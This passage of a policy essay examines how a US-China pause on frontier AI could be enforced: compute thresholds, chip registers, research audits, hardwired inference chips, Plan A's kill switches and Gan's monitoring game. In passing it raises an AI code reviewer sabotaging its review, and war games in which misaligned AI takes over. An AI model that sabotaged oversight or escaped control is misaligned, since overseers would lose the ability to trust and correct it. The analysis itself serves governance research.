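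The agreement prohibits training runs whose total compute exceeds a "Strict Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The Strict Threshold is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, and some models that people can already download took more compute to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. They set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

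No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations, so the limits fit together reasonably well. A data centre just under the new American licensing limit of 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in about 15 days. The American rule is meant to keep Chinese companies behind, which requires far less precision than a halt.

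Domestic police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, informants and short-notice inspections. Owners would then move them to monitored sites. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access, mainly to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this work, allowing fewer visits and more freedom for harmless uses, but these mechanisms have not yet been developed.

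Countries that refused to join could face export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a superintelligence project. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher includes destroying infrastructure among the options. This threat might deter cheating, but it also makes false alarms dangerous, and Scher acknowledges that harmless and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart.

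Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would lose beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak secrets. The plan would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective before it is adopted.

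### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

The main technical objection to any compute threshold is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. In a few years, a training run that is too small to be dangerous today may be large enough, while still under the threshold.

If Fithian is right that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a model of that capability threefold or sixfold each year. The threefold rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate of past progress in language models. After *t* years, the requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP divided by 3^*t* or 6^*t*. The table shows this requirement and how long the run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

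| Years from now | Threefold gains: compute needed | Time on 16 H100s | Sixfold gains: compute needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 2,000 years | 10²⁷ | 2,000 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 220 years | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 55 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 24 years | 7.7 × 10²³ | 18 months |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 years | 2.1 × 10²² | About two weeks |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²² | 12 days | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 17 minutes |

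The requirement falls below the Strict Threshold after 6.3 years with threefold annual gains and after 3.9 years with sixfold gains. The 17 minutes in the last row is a reason to doubt that sixfold gains could continue for a decade, rather than a forecast. But even threefold gains would make a fixed threshold ineffective well before the end of a ten-year pause.

The draft agreement allows regulators to lower the threshold as methods improve. Each tenfold cut offsets only 2.1 years of progress if methods improve threefold a year, or 1.3 years if they improve sixfold, and it brings more universities and ordinary companies under supervision. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post introducing a paper called *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which nobody can reliably catch a training run. Lowering the threshold below that point would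 not help.

*AI breakout time* proposes basing the limits on how long a cheat would need to reach a dangerous capability, instead of on a fixed amount of compute. That time is the right quantity to target, but inspectors would have to keep estimating how good secret algorithms might be. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity also avoid relying on a fixed amount of compute, since they apply to the trained model however little compute it took, but they work only for models the regulator knows about.

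The table may overstate the danger from small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites research finding that several of the most important algorithmic advances help large training runs more than small ones. A gain measured at 10²⁷ FLOP may therefore be much smaller on 16 chips.

The other reply is to slow the gains themselves by restricting research. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for research and compute, 10 per cent of the effort produces improvement about a third as fast. Models like Astra would then drop below the Strict Threshold after 20 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. This delay is much longer than the one gained by cutting the threshold tenfold,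 so a long halt depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce limits on research.

### Checking what researchers work on

Research is harder to observe than training. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A researcher could do such work on hardware that the draft agreement doesn't monitor, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

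Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs enough chips to attract inspectors' attention. It also helps inspectors that few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher's estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whom one counts, with tens of thousands as a reasonable middle figure.

He lists 28 methods but does not say which research a government should forbid. Eight would help uncover secret projects, 12 apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop knowledge and research-capable models from spreading. The table arranges some of the 28 methods roughly from least to most intrusive.

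| Method | What it exposes | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards and asylum | What an insider chooses to report | An American securities regulator has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Needs a willing insider |
| Interviews with researchers | Their work since the ban | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff | People can lie |
| Resident auditors | A laboratory's daily work | Inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | They see only declared laboratories |
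| AI review of code | All code, experiment logs and research documents | AI tools that look for bugs | A company can withhold code or trick the reviewing AI |
| Monitoring software | What researchers do on their work devices | Common in companies and classified work | Misses private devices |
| Search warrants and surprise inspections | Premises, files and computers | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any facility | No state has yet used that right |
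| Lie detectors | A person's reactions to questions | CIA and NSA staff must take them | Scientists have not established that they work |

Scher's informal ranking puts whistleblowing first among the ways to find secret projects and AI review of code first among the ways to check declared organisations. He says some methods are not ready and others might turn out to be undesirable, and he offers the list as a starting point for further research. Five of the 28 methods, such as having leaders publicly condemn violations, discourage cheating rather than detect it, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

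Much of this, including code review, is still only a design. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only that a file contains a forbidden training method, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tampered with the reviewer. They would also have to trust the AI not to sabotage the review, even though the agreement exists because people can't yet trust powerful AI.

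Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Monitoring these systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading scientists' messages, but they are very easy to copy, and a small one might run on a home computer. His estimate that a ban would cut research effort to a tenth or less relies on the fear of prison, which does not deter AI systems. Limiting research therefore still requires controlling the chips that run these systems, and the compute thresholds in turn depend on the research limits.

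### Smuggled chips, scattered chips and secret sites

Determined buyers can get around chip export controls by buying before the rules take effect. IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled chip components before the controls began, and that DeepSeek trained leading models on American chips it had bought legally before the delayed rules covered them. A pause announced months in advance would give everyone the same chance to stock up.

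Fithian argues that small leaks of chips don't matter because all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. He is right that a smuggler would struggle to overtake the frontier today, but catching up takes less hardware. About 32,000 H100s could repeat a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a year. They would cost $1 billion at 2025 prices and draw around 45 megawatts, which is within the means of many governments. If efficiency tripled every year, about 400 chips would be enough after four years, so Fithian's argument holds at the start of a pause but weakens each year.

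China is also building its own chip supply chain. Alibaba's chief executive says its next generation of Qwen models is training on the company's in-house chips, and according to The Korea Times, Chinese developers think American restrictions could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Fithian replies that China can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs other components from abroad. A decade-long agreement could not count on China remaining dependent on foreign technology, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

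A cheat could spread a training run over many small sites instead of hiding one large one. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that this is difficult because every chip in a run has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Developers therefore pack chips together and connect them with very fast links. With perfect links, 24 hidden clusters of 16 H100s, worth about $12 million in total, would reach the Strict Threshold in a month. Ordinary internet connections would slow this down, but researchers are working on training methods that need less communication.

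According to *The Closing Window*, the loss of control from distributed training would be difficult to reverse. Scher suggests banning research on distributed training because it endangers verification. A ban would help only if existing distributed training methods aren't already good enough. Operating 24 sites takes more people and purchases than operating one, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more to find.

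A secret project benefits if legal chip production continues during a pause. Gan points out that compute keeps growing even when everyone complies, so a country that later cheats needs less time to reach the frontier as it stood when the pause began, even though its models were no better to begin with. More chips in circulation also make it easier to lose track of some. Inspectors would have an easier job if factories stopped making chips that can train frontier models.

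### Chips that run models but don't train them

The "hardwired" pause proposed in October 2026 takes this approach. To train a model, chips run examples through it, measure the errors, send corrections back through the model and update its parameters. Inference, or running a trained model, requires only the first of these steps. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who helped write the plan, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training. It could also block any model that had not passed a safety review.

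Training and inference already favour different hardware. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, write that mainstream AI chips are extremely fast at arithmetic but have too little memory to hold a modern model, whereas generating text needs little arithmetic and a lot of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists inference products from Qualcomm and a contract worth over $10 billion for 750 megawatts of inference capacity. However, companies sell such hardware because it is cheap to run, and it may still be able to train models, even if inefficiently.

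Building one model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits is a much stronger barrier, because nobody can update them. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites one such product, the HC1 from the start-up Taalas, which runs the small Llama 3.1 8B model at up to 17,000 tokens a second by the company's count. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. The technology therefore exists, though at a far smaller scale than a frontier model would need.

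The commercial weakness of a chip built for a single model is that the model goes out of date. The technology podcast Latent Space put the Taalas chip about a year and a half behind the frontier. One of its guests estimated that a company could design and prepare such a chip for $200 million, which it would recover by saving 20 per cent on $1 billion of inference. During a pause the leading model would not be overtaken, so these chips would become a better investment and the plan would give manufacturers a reason to switch.

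The plan does less about existing chips. Governments would register them, check that they aren't training frontier models, and phase them out once replacements are available. That could take years, and until then the pause would depend on the same unfinished auditing tools as the other proposals. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the register misses 1 per cent, the missing 200,000 could together repeat a 10²⁷ FLOP run in two months. Most would probably be scattered among owners who had neglected to report them, but inspectors could not assume so.

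Another concern is that inference-only chips could be converted back to training if they remain programmable. If such a chip trained 100 times less efficiently than an ordinary one (an invented figure), algorithms that became three times more efficient each year would cancel the disadvantage in 4.2 years, and a sixfold yearly gain would do so in 2.6. In Mint, the Berkeley professors expect that a pause could last a decade or more, but acknowledge that its length depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, and that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide.

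Inference can also improve AI without training on the same chip. Somala notes in *Ban the H20* that reasoning models perform better when they use more computing power per question, and that their answers can serve as training data for stronger models. A country with plenty of inference-only chips could produce such data in bulk and train on a small hidden cluster. It could also use the chips to run agents that search for better algorithms. Restricting the chips to approved models would not prevent this if those models were already good researchers, so the plan also needs limits on how people use those models.

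Lui considers inference-only verification useful but worries about putting most of the technical and political effort into it. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is technically harder but would let some training continue. The hardwired plan would also allow some training, in internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Each preserve would need the harder kind of audit, although a few sites are easier to watch than thousands.

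The economic cost of a production stop is uncertain. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected the company to sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027, according to IFP. A stop would put much of that at risk, but not all, because customers would still want chips to run existing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent and Intel's 6 when American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that a pause would not slow growth much, because customers could keep using current models. But he was discussing a pause in developing new models, and an order to stop making Nvidia's main products would be a far greater shock.

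A pause might hurt chip buyers less than AI users. The Berkeley professors warn that it could turn the companies that own today's best models into privileged monopolists, because no newcomer could train a rival. Governments would then have to regulate what those companies charge and whom they serve until the pause ended.

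## An agreement between the United States and China

Chip registers, audits and hardwired chips can restrain the leading developers only if the American and Chinese governments both accept them. A government that slows its own companies while the other keeps racing may lose the lead, and with it much of its influence over how the strongest AI systems behave. President Trump opposes strict rules partly for this reason, and Amodei makes a similar argument in rejecting a pause.

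The seriousness of the objection depends on how far China is behind the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead, citing Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project uses an estimate of four to eight months, and Amodei uses six to twelve. Comparisons of public models may understate the gap, because by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back some of their best systems.

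If the leader halted with China six months behind, China could take more than six months to catch up. Gan distinguishes a follower's own research from diffusion, in which the follower picks up the leader's ideas from papers, products and leaks. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

Suppose a follower is 6 units behind and has been keeping pace at 1 unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, in this case 0.8/6, or 13 per cent. If the leader halts,

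catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is that fraction and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Here *u* is 4, so the follower needs ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. If it had relied on its own research alone, it would have needed six.

Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgements and calculates that diffusion must then supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that project, similarly calls a lot of Chinese progress "parasitic" on American progress. He concludes that the most effective way to slow China down is for the United States to slow down.

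This may be too optimistic. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research only as fast as the leader could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, which looks low for a country with several strong developers. If a follower six months behind keeps pace entirely through its own research, it catches a halted leader in six months with half the leader's compute, or in 4.4 months with equal compute.

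The timing of a slowdown matters too. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 29 per cent if the leader pauses for a year and devotes its research to safety. But two of the domestic rules discussed earlier, a monthly cap on risk and a delay before companies may use new models for research, raise the global risk to 97 and 87 per cent respectively. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, so a follower that keeps racing can catch up and add its own risk. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the climb. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the year's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

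### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for getting the United States and China to slow AI development together. It was written by six people, including Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, and presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios notes that Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

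In the new scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 and stop frontier development for about six months while they install equipment to check each other's data centres. Development then continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

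The plan has four principles. The countries gain time by forbidding AI systems to improve themselves rapidly. They make frontier research public, including training methods and experiments, but protect customers' data and the models' parameters. They let developers in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no company or government controls the only powerful AI. And they design the deal so that, if it broke down, the world would return to roughly where it stood before.

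Under that last principle, each country would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. New chips might stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could seize the other's sites without attacking its territory. Kokotajlo would accept other host countries if Canada declined. He wants destruction to be so expensive that neither country would threaten it over a tariff, but he also wants it to be possible without bloodshed so that it doesn't start a war.

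*Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the deal would cover 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and helped write the plan, adds that treaties tend to collapse and that training keeps getting cheaper. The deal's protection is therefore temporary, and the countries have to use that time to make progress on alignment, mainly by putting vast numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on it under guard.

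Alexander thinks China might want an agreement because it is behind and the deal would amount to an enforced tie. To persuade the United States, Kokotajlo appeals to fears of losing control of AI, of war, and of a president or chief executive who has the only superintelligence and could become a dictator. A security official who doubts one of these dangers might still accept another. Even so, the authors give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

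### The critics

People who otherwise like the plan disagree about open research. A METR employee argues for it in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*. To assess AI companies' risks, METR had to send them questions it could justify in advance as relevant, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of requesting the blueprints. If research were public, outsiders could find problems they had not thought to ask about.

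Kokotajlo concedes that with open research, companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose a large part of its lead. He considers it the part of the plan least likely to happen and expects the world to settle for outside auditors. His co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he distrusts auditors, who might visit only once a month or mistake dangerous work for harmless alignment research.

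A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A on LessWrong objected that publishing research could hasten disaster, because someone might find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader would make it a crime to spread such ideas. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan does restrict algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if only the two governments had the efficient method, since each could then use it secretly. The first reader admitted that this would still be very bad. Keeping the method from everyone else would do little to build trust between the United States and China.

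Others doubt that officials could keep up. In one reader's invented example, an Indian company publishes a training method that seems only to make its model smoother to use. Academics suspect that it also makes the model smarter. An American agency with 200 staff is busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it opens talks, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The reader thinks that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by half at most.

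This reader proposed that governments instead destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that make them. Rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier models again might take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would be much less alarming. One of the authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would have a far greater advantage in a world that had given up its large data centres. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that governments willing to blow up their own factories would bomb any hidden project they discovered. The reader's simpler plan seems easier to enforce, but both governments would have to accept a much larger economic loss at the start.

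Readers also criticized the plan's politics. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought a government convinced of the danger would simply take over the AI companies. A reader in *ai 2040 plan a thread* suspected much of the scenario was too outlandish to persuade policymakers.

Kokotajlo no longer thinks the deal with China should come first, mostly, he says, because of feedback from a variety of people. He is sympathetic to the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that domestic issues might drive AI policy more than the rivalry with China does, and thinks his team may have conceded too much in assuming that Americans would accept regulation only if China did too. He would now start with American rules, such as requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute for customers, and then invite China to match them. He thinks Chinese officials would take the proposal more seriously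 if the United States had already restrained its own industry. By Gan's figures, a modest slowdown of this kind leaves time for talks, but not for years of them.

The group has also run about 100 war games on the problem, with people playing governments, companies and AI systems. In many of them the two countries agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late. About ten games began with both sides already interested in a deal, and those went better on average. In roughly two cases, however, the players limited compute without making research transparent and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. War games can show how a plan might fail, but how often an outcome occurs in them is better evidence about the players than about what would really happen.

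### Gan's agreement game

Plan A depends on neither country gaining from secret cheating, and Gan works out when that holds. Each country can pause or advance. If both pause, each scores 2.5, and if both advance, each scores 1. If one advances while the other stays paused, the first scores 3.2 and the second 0.6. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that the countries can now pay for monitoring. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both score 1.

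Let *p* be the chance of catching a cheat before its advance becomes decisive. Cheating has an expected payoff of 1*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), compared with 2.5 for complying. Complying is at least as good when *p* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection, although at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success.

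If monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of exposure within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Setting this equal to 32 per cent gives

*m* = 0.383 / *w*

so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate the window has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months.

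The window shrinks during the pause because chips keep piling up, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
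| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would lose more by doing so than they would gain from the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart after catching a cheat, that point comes earlier, at month 10.9.

An agreement can last longer if it makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third if both countries promise to do the same safety research and can check that they do. Applying the same cut to the game raises the score for cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and the burden of monitoring easier to bear. The countries then need a window of only 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

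Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the necessary window to 3.45 months and sustains cooperation through month 31.8 of the example 36-month pause. The game stops applying at that point because a country that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart, not because the agreement fails. If the cost of monitoring doubles, the countries never agree.

Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the basic agreement survives. Extended beyond his example, Gan's equations imply that after four years of compute growth, the follower would need only about two months to catch up. Even if the countries matched each other's safety research and halved the cost of monitoring, they would need that window to be about 2.7 months, so the agreement would no longer hold with a year of the pause left.

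Plan A partly addresses this by providing for kill switches that could destroy new data centres. If they worked, a country that cheated would have to rely on the compute that existed when the deal began, and the window would stay close to its original length. The kill switches are therefore much more important to a five-year pause than they might seem, odd as they are, but the technology for them is still unproven.

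Two of Plan A's other principles make the problem harder. Letting other countries reach the frontier turns a leader and a follower into equals, and Gan finds that equals have less time to react. If a secret lead becomes decisive only after 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4. If six months is enough, cooperation never starts. Open research also speeds up diffusion while the leader is still advancing. Halving the diffusion rate would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so a faster rate should shorten it.

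### What the dates depend on

These dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan made up the values that the countries place on survival and control, as well as the amount of resources that monitoring uses. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the leader's own secret programme would take 12 months to become decisive, however much compute it gains. Monitoring uses only resources in the game, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

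It also matters what "decisive" means. Gan treats being overtaken as losing. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the paused leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first because it is much faster once it restarts. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military crisis.

The game also assumes a lower risk than the scenario it is based on, giving a race a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than 80 per cent. If the leader believed the higher figure, it would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, and a rival that knew this would have no reason to fear being caught. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less dangerous. With the scenario's risks, cooperation works only between about months 6 and 10.

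If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, the threat to restart is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement barely lasts a few days at the original monitoring cost. Greater fear therefore helps an agreement up to a point, beyond which it makes the threat to restart less believable. The general pattern is more robust than any of the dates. In every variation Gan tried in which the countries had a window at all, the window was shorter after two years than at the start.

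### How an agreement should end

Governments will hesitate to sign an agreement if they cannot see how they would get out of it. Finke examined the Biological Weapons Convention, START, the Montreal Protocol and other treaties, and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its aim. Their exit clauses mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

Finke's paper concerns a cap on training compute, which the parties would raise in steps. A condition for raising it should meet four tests, in descending order of importance:

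- It should track whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper.
- It should leave countries enough sovereignty that they would rather stay than cheat.
- The parties should be able to agree on whether someone has met it.
- It should resemble conditions that have worked in earlier treaties.

An agreement between the United States and China could end on a fixed date, which is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents. But the date would arrive whether or not anyone had solved the problem that prompted the agreement, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of safety experts could judge the danger more accurately, but the governments may disagree with it about which dangers count. Some governments care most about rogue AI and others about unemployment, and few would let a panel decide for them. An agreement with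 no provision for ending would avoid those disputes, but it may outlast the danger or lead a country to break it.

Ranking accuracy first depends on the assumption that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke expects that less fearful parties would care more about sovereignty and verification, which would favour the cruder conditions.

He recommends a compromise. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation founded at the start would use that time to work out when development could safely continue. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that if a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to compete, the members would have a chance to respond before it finished building a data centre.

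Gan's calculation is another argument for a fixed period. In his model, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, so it could not get ahead in a pause of a year or less before the leader restarted on schedule. A short first term would therefore need much less monitoring of the follower than a five-year one. Each renewal would be harder than the last because more chips would have piled up, and Gan does not model a series of renewals.

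### Arms, ozone and anthrax

Rivals have restrained themselves before. When they succeeded, each side could count something that mattered, and minor cheating brought little advantage.

Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow dealt with missiles, silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see and inspectors can count. New START, the last of the treaties, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors did not need to find everything, because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between arsenals of that size. An American assessment of START in 1989, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered and having time to respond as separate problems. AI data centres are about as visible as missile silos. The difficulty is responding in time, because an illegal AI system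 that can do AI research, unlike an illegal missile, may be able to build better versions of itself.

Astral Codex Ten also uses this history as a warning that agreements can break down, even over disputes unrelated to the weapons. Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Kokotajlo thinks uncontrolled AI could well turn on the country that owns it, whereas nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do so. A government that believes this has a reason to hold back even if its rival does not.

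The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and members stopped trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating also leaves a trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, later traced much of it to eastern China, and then saw the emissions fall again.

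As in the ozone case, the chip supply chain has few producers, and inference-only chips could serve as a substitute. But air monitoring can't detect training runs the way it detects ozone-depleting gases, and the profits from frontier AI are much larger than those from refrigerants.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can fail without verification. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned an entire class of weapons, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Some of them believed that the Americans were cheating too. Because the equipment could also make vaccines, satellite pictures of the buildings could not prove a violation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.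 The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

AI research is closer to this case than to missiles, since alignment work and capability work use the same computers, staff and methods. Counting chips would make an AI agreement easier to verify than the convention, but an agreement that also had to restrict research would share some of the convention's weakness. The Soviet programme is a reason to settle inspection before signing.

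### Where the two governments stand

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. An incident channel could keep an accident like the attack on Hugging Face from being mistaken for an act of war, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

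The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

The Chinese government has long presented itself as a supporter of international AI governance, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. But supporting governance is different from wanting a pause. When Anthropic called for a slowdown mechanism in June, scholars at Fudan University responded by pointing to the company's stock market plans. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder why the leading companies began calling for restraint while they were ahead.

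In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo guesses that China's leaders do not worry much about losing control of AI and think their position will improve with time, which would give them little reason to sign an agreement. He expects this to change if they see more incidents or conclude that their shortage of chips will keep them behind. He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because the leading country is more tempted to continue.

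American export controls may have made a deal less likely by encouraging chip smuggling. If smugglers bring enough chips into China, even the Chinese government may not know where they all are, and it could not prove its good faith to Washington even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

In December 2026 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, argued for an international standards body as a nearer-term step. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues, describes how such a body could certify countries whose regulators meet common standards, without policing companies itself, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Members could refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries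 specialised chips, so a country would lose trade by staying outside, as with the Montreal Protocol.

A standards body would require much less than Plan A, because neither government would have to stop training or let its rival switch off its data centres. For the same reason, it would not end the race between them. It would also cover only civilian AI, leaving out the military projects that each side fears most. Its main value for a later agreement would be technical, because the two countries' experts need tests that both sides accept before the countries can raise a capability ceiling together. The experts can start work on these tests while their presidents still disagree about whether to slow down.

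## Building different systems and preparing society

A treaty, a checkpoint or a halt in chip production works only if someone can make the leading developers obey it. Two other approaches can narrow the gap between AI development and society's readiness without first slowing everyone down. Developers could build kinds of AI that are easier to control, and everyone else could prepare sooner for the kinds that are coming.

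Both approaches go back to Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, but that governments and funders can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs before new weapons. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

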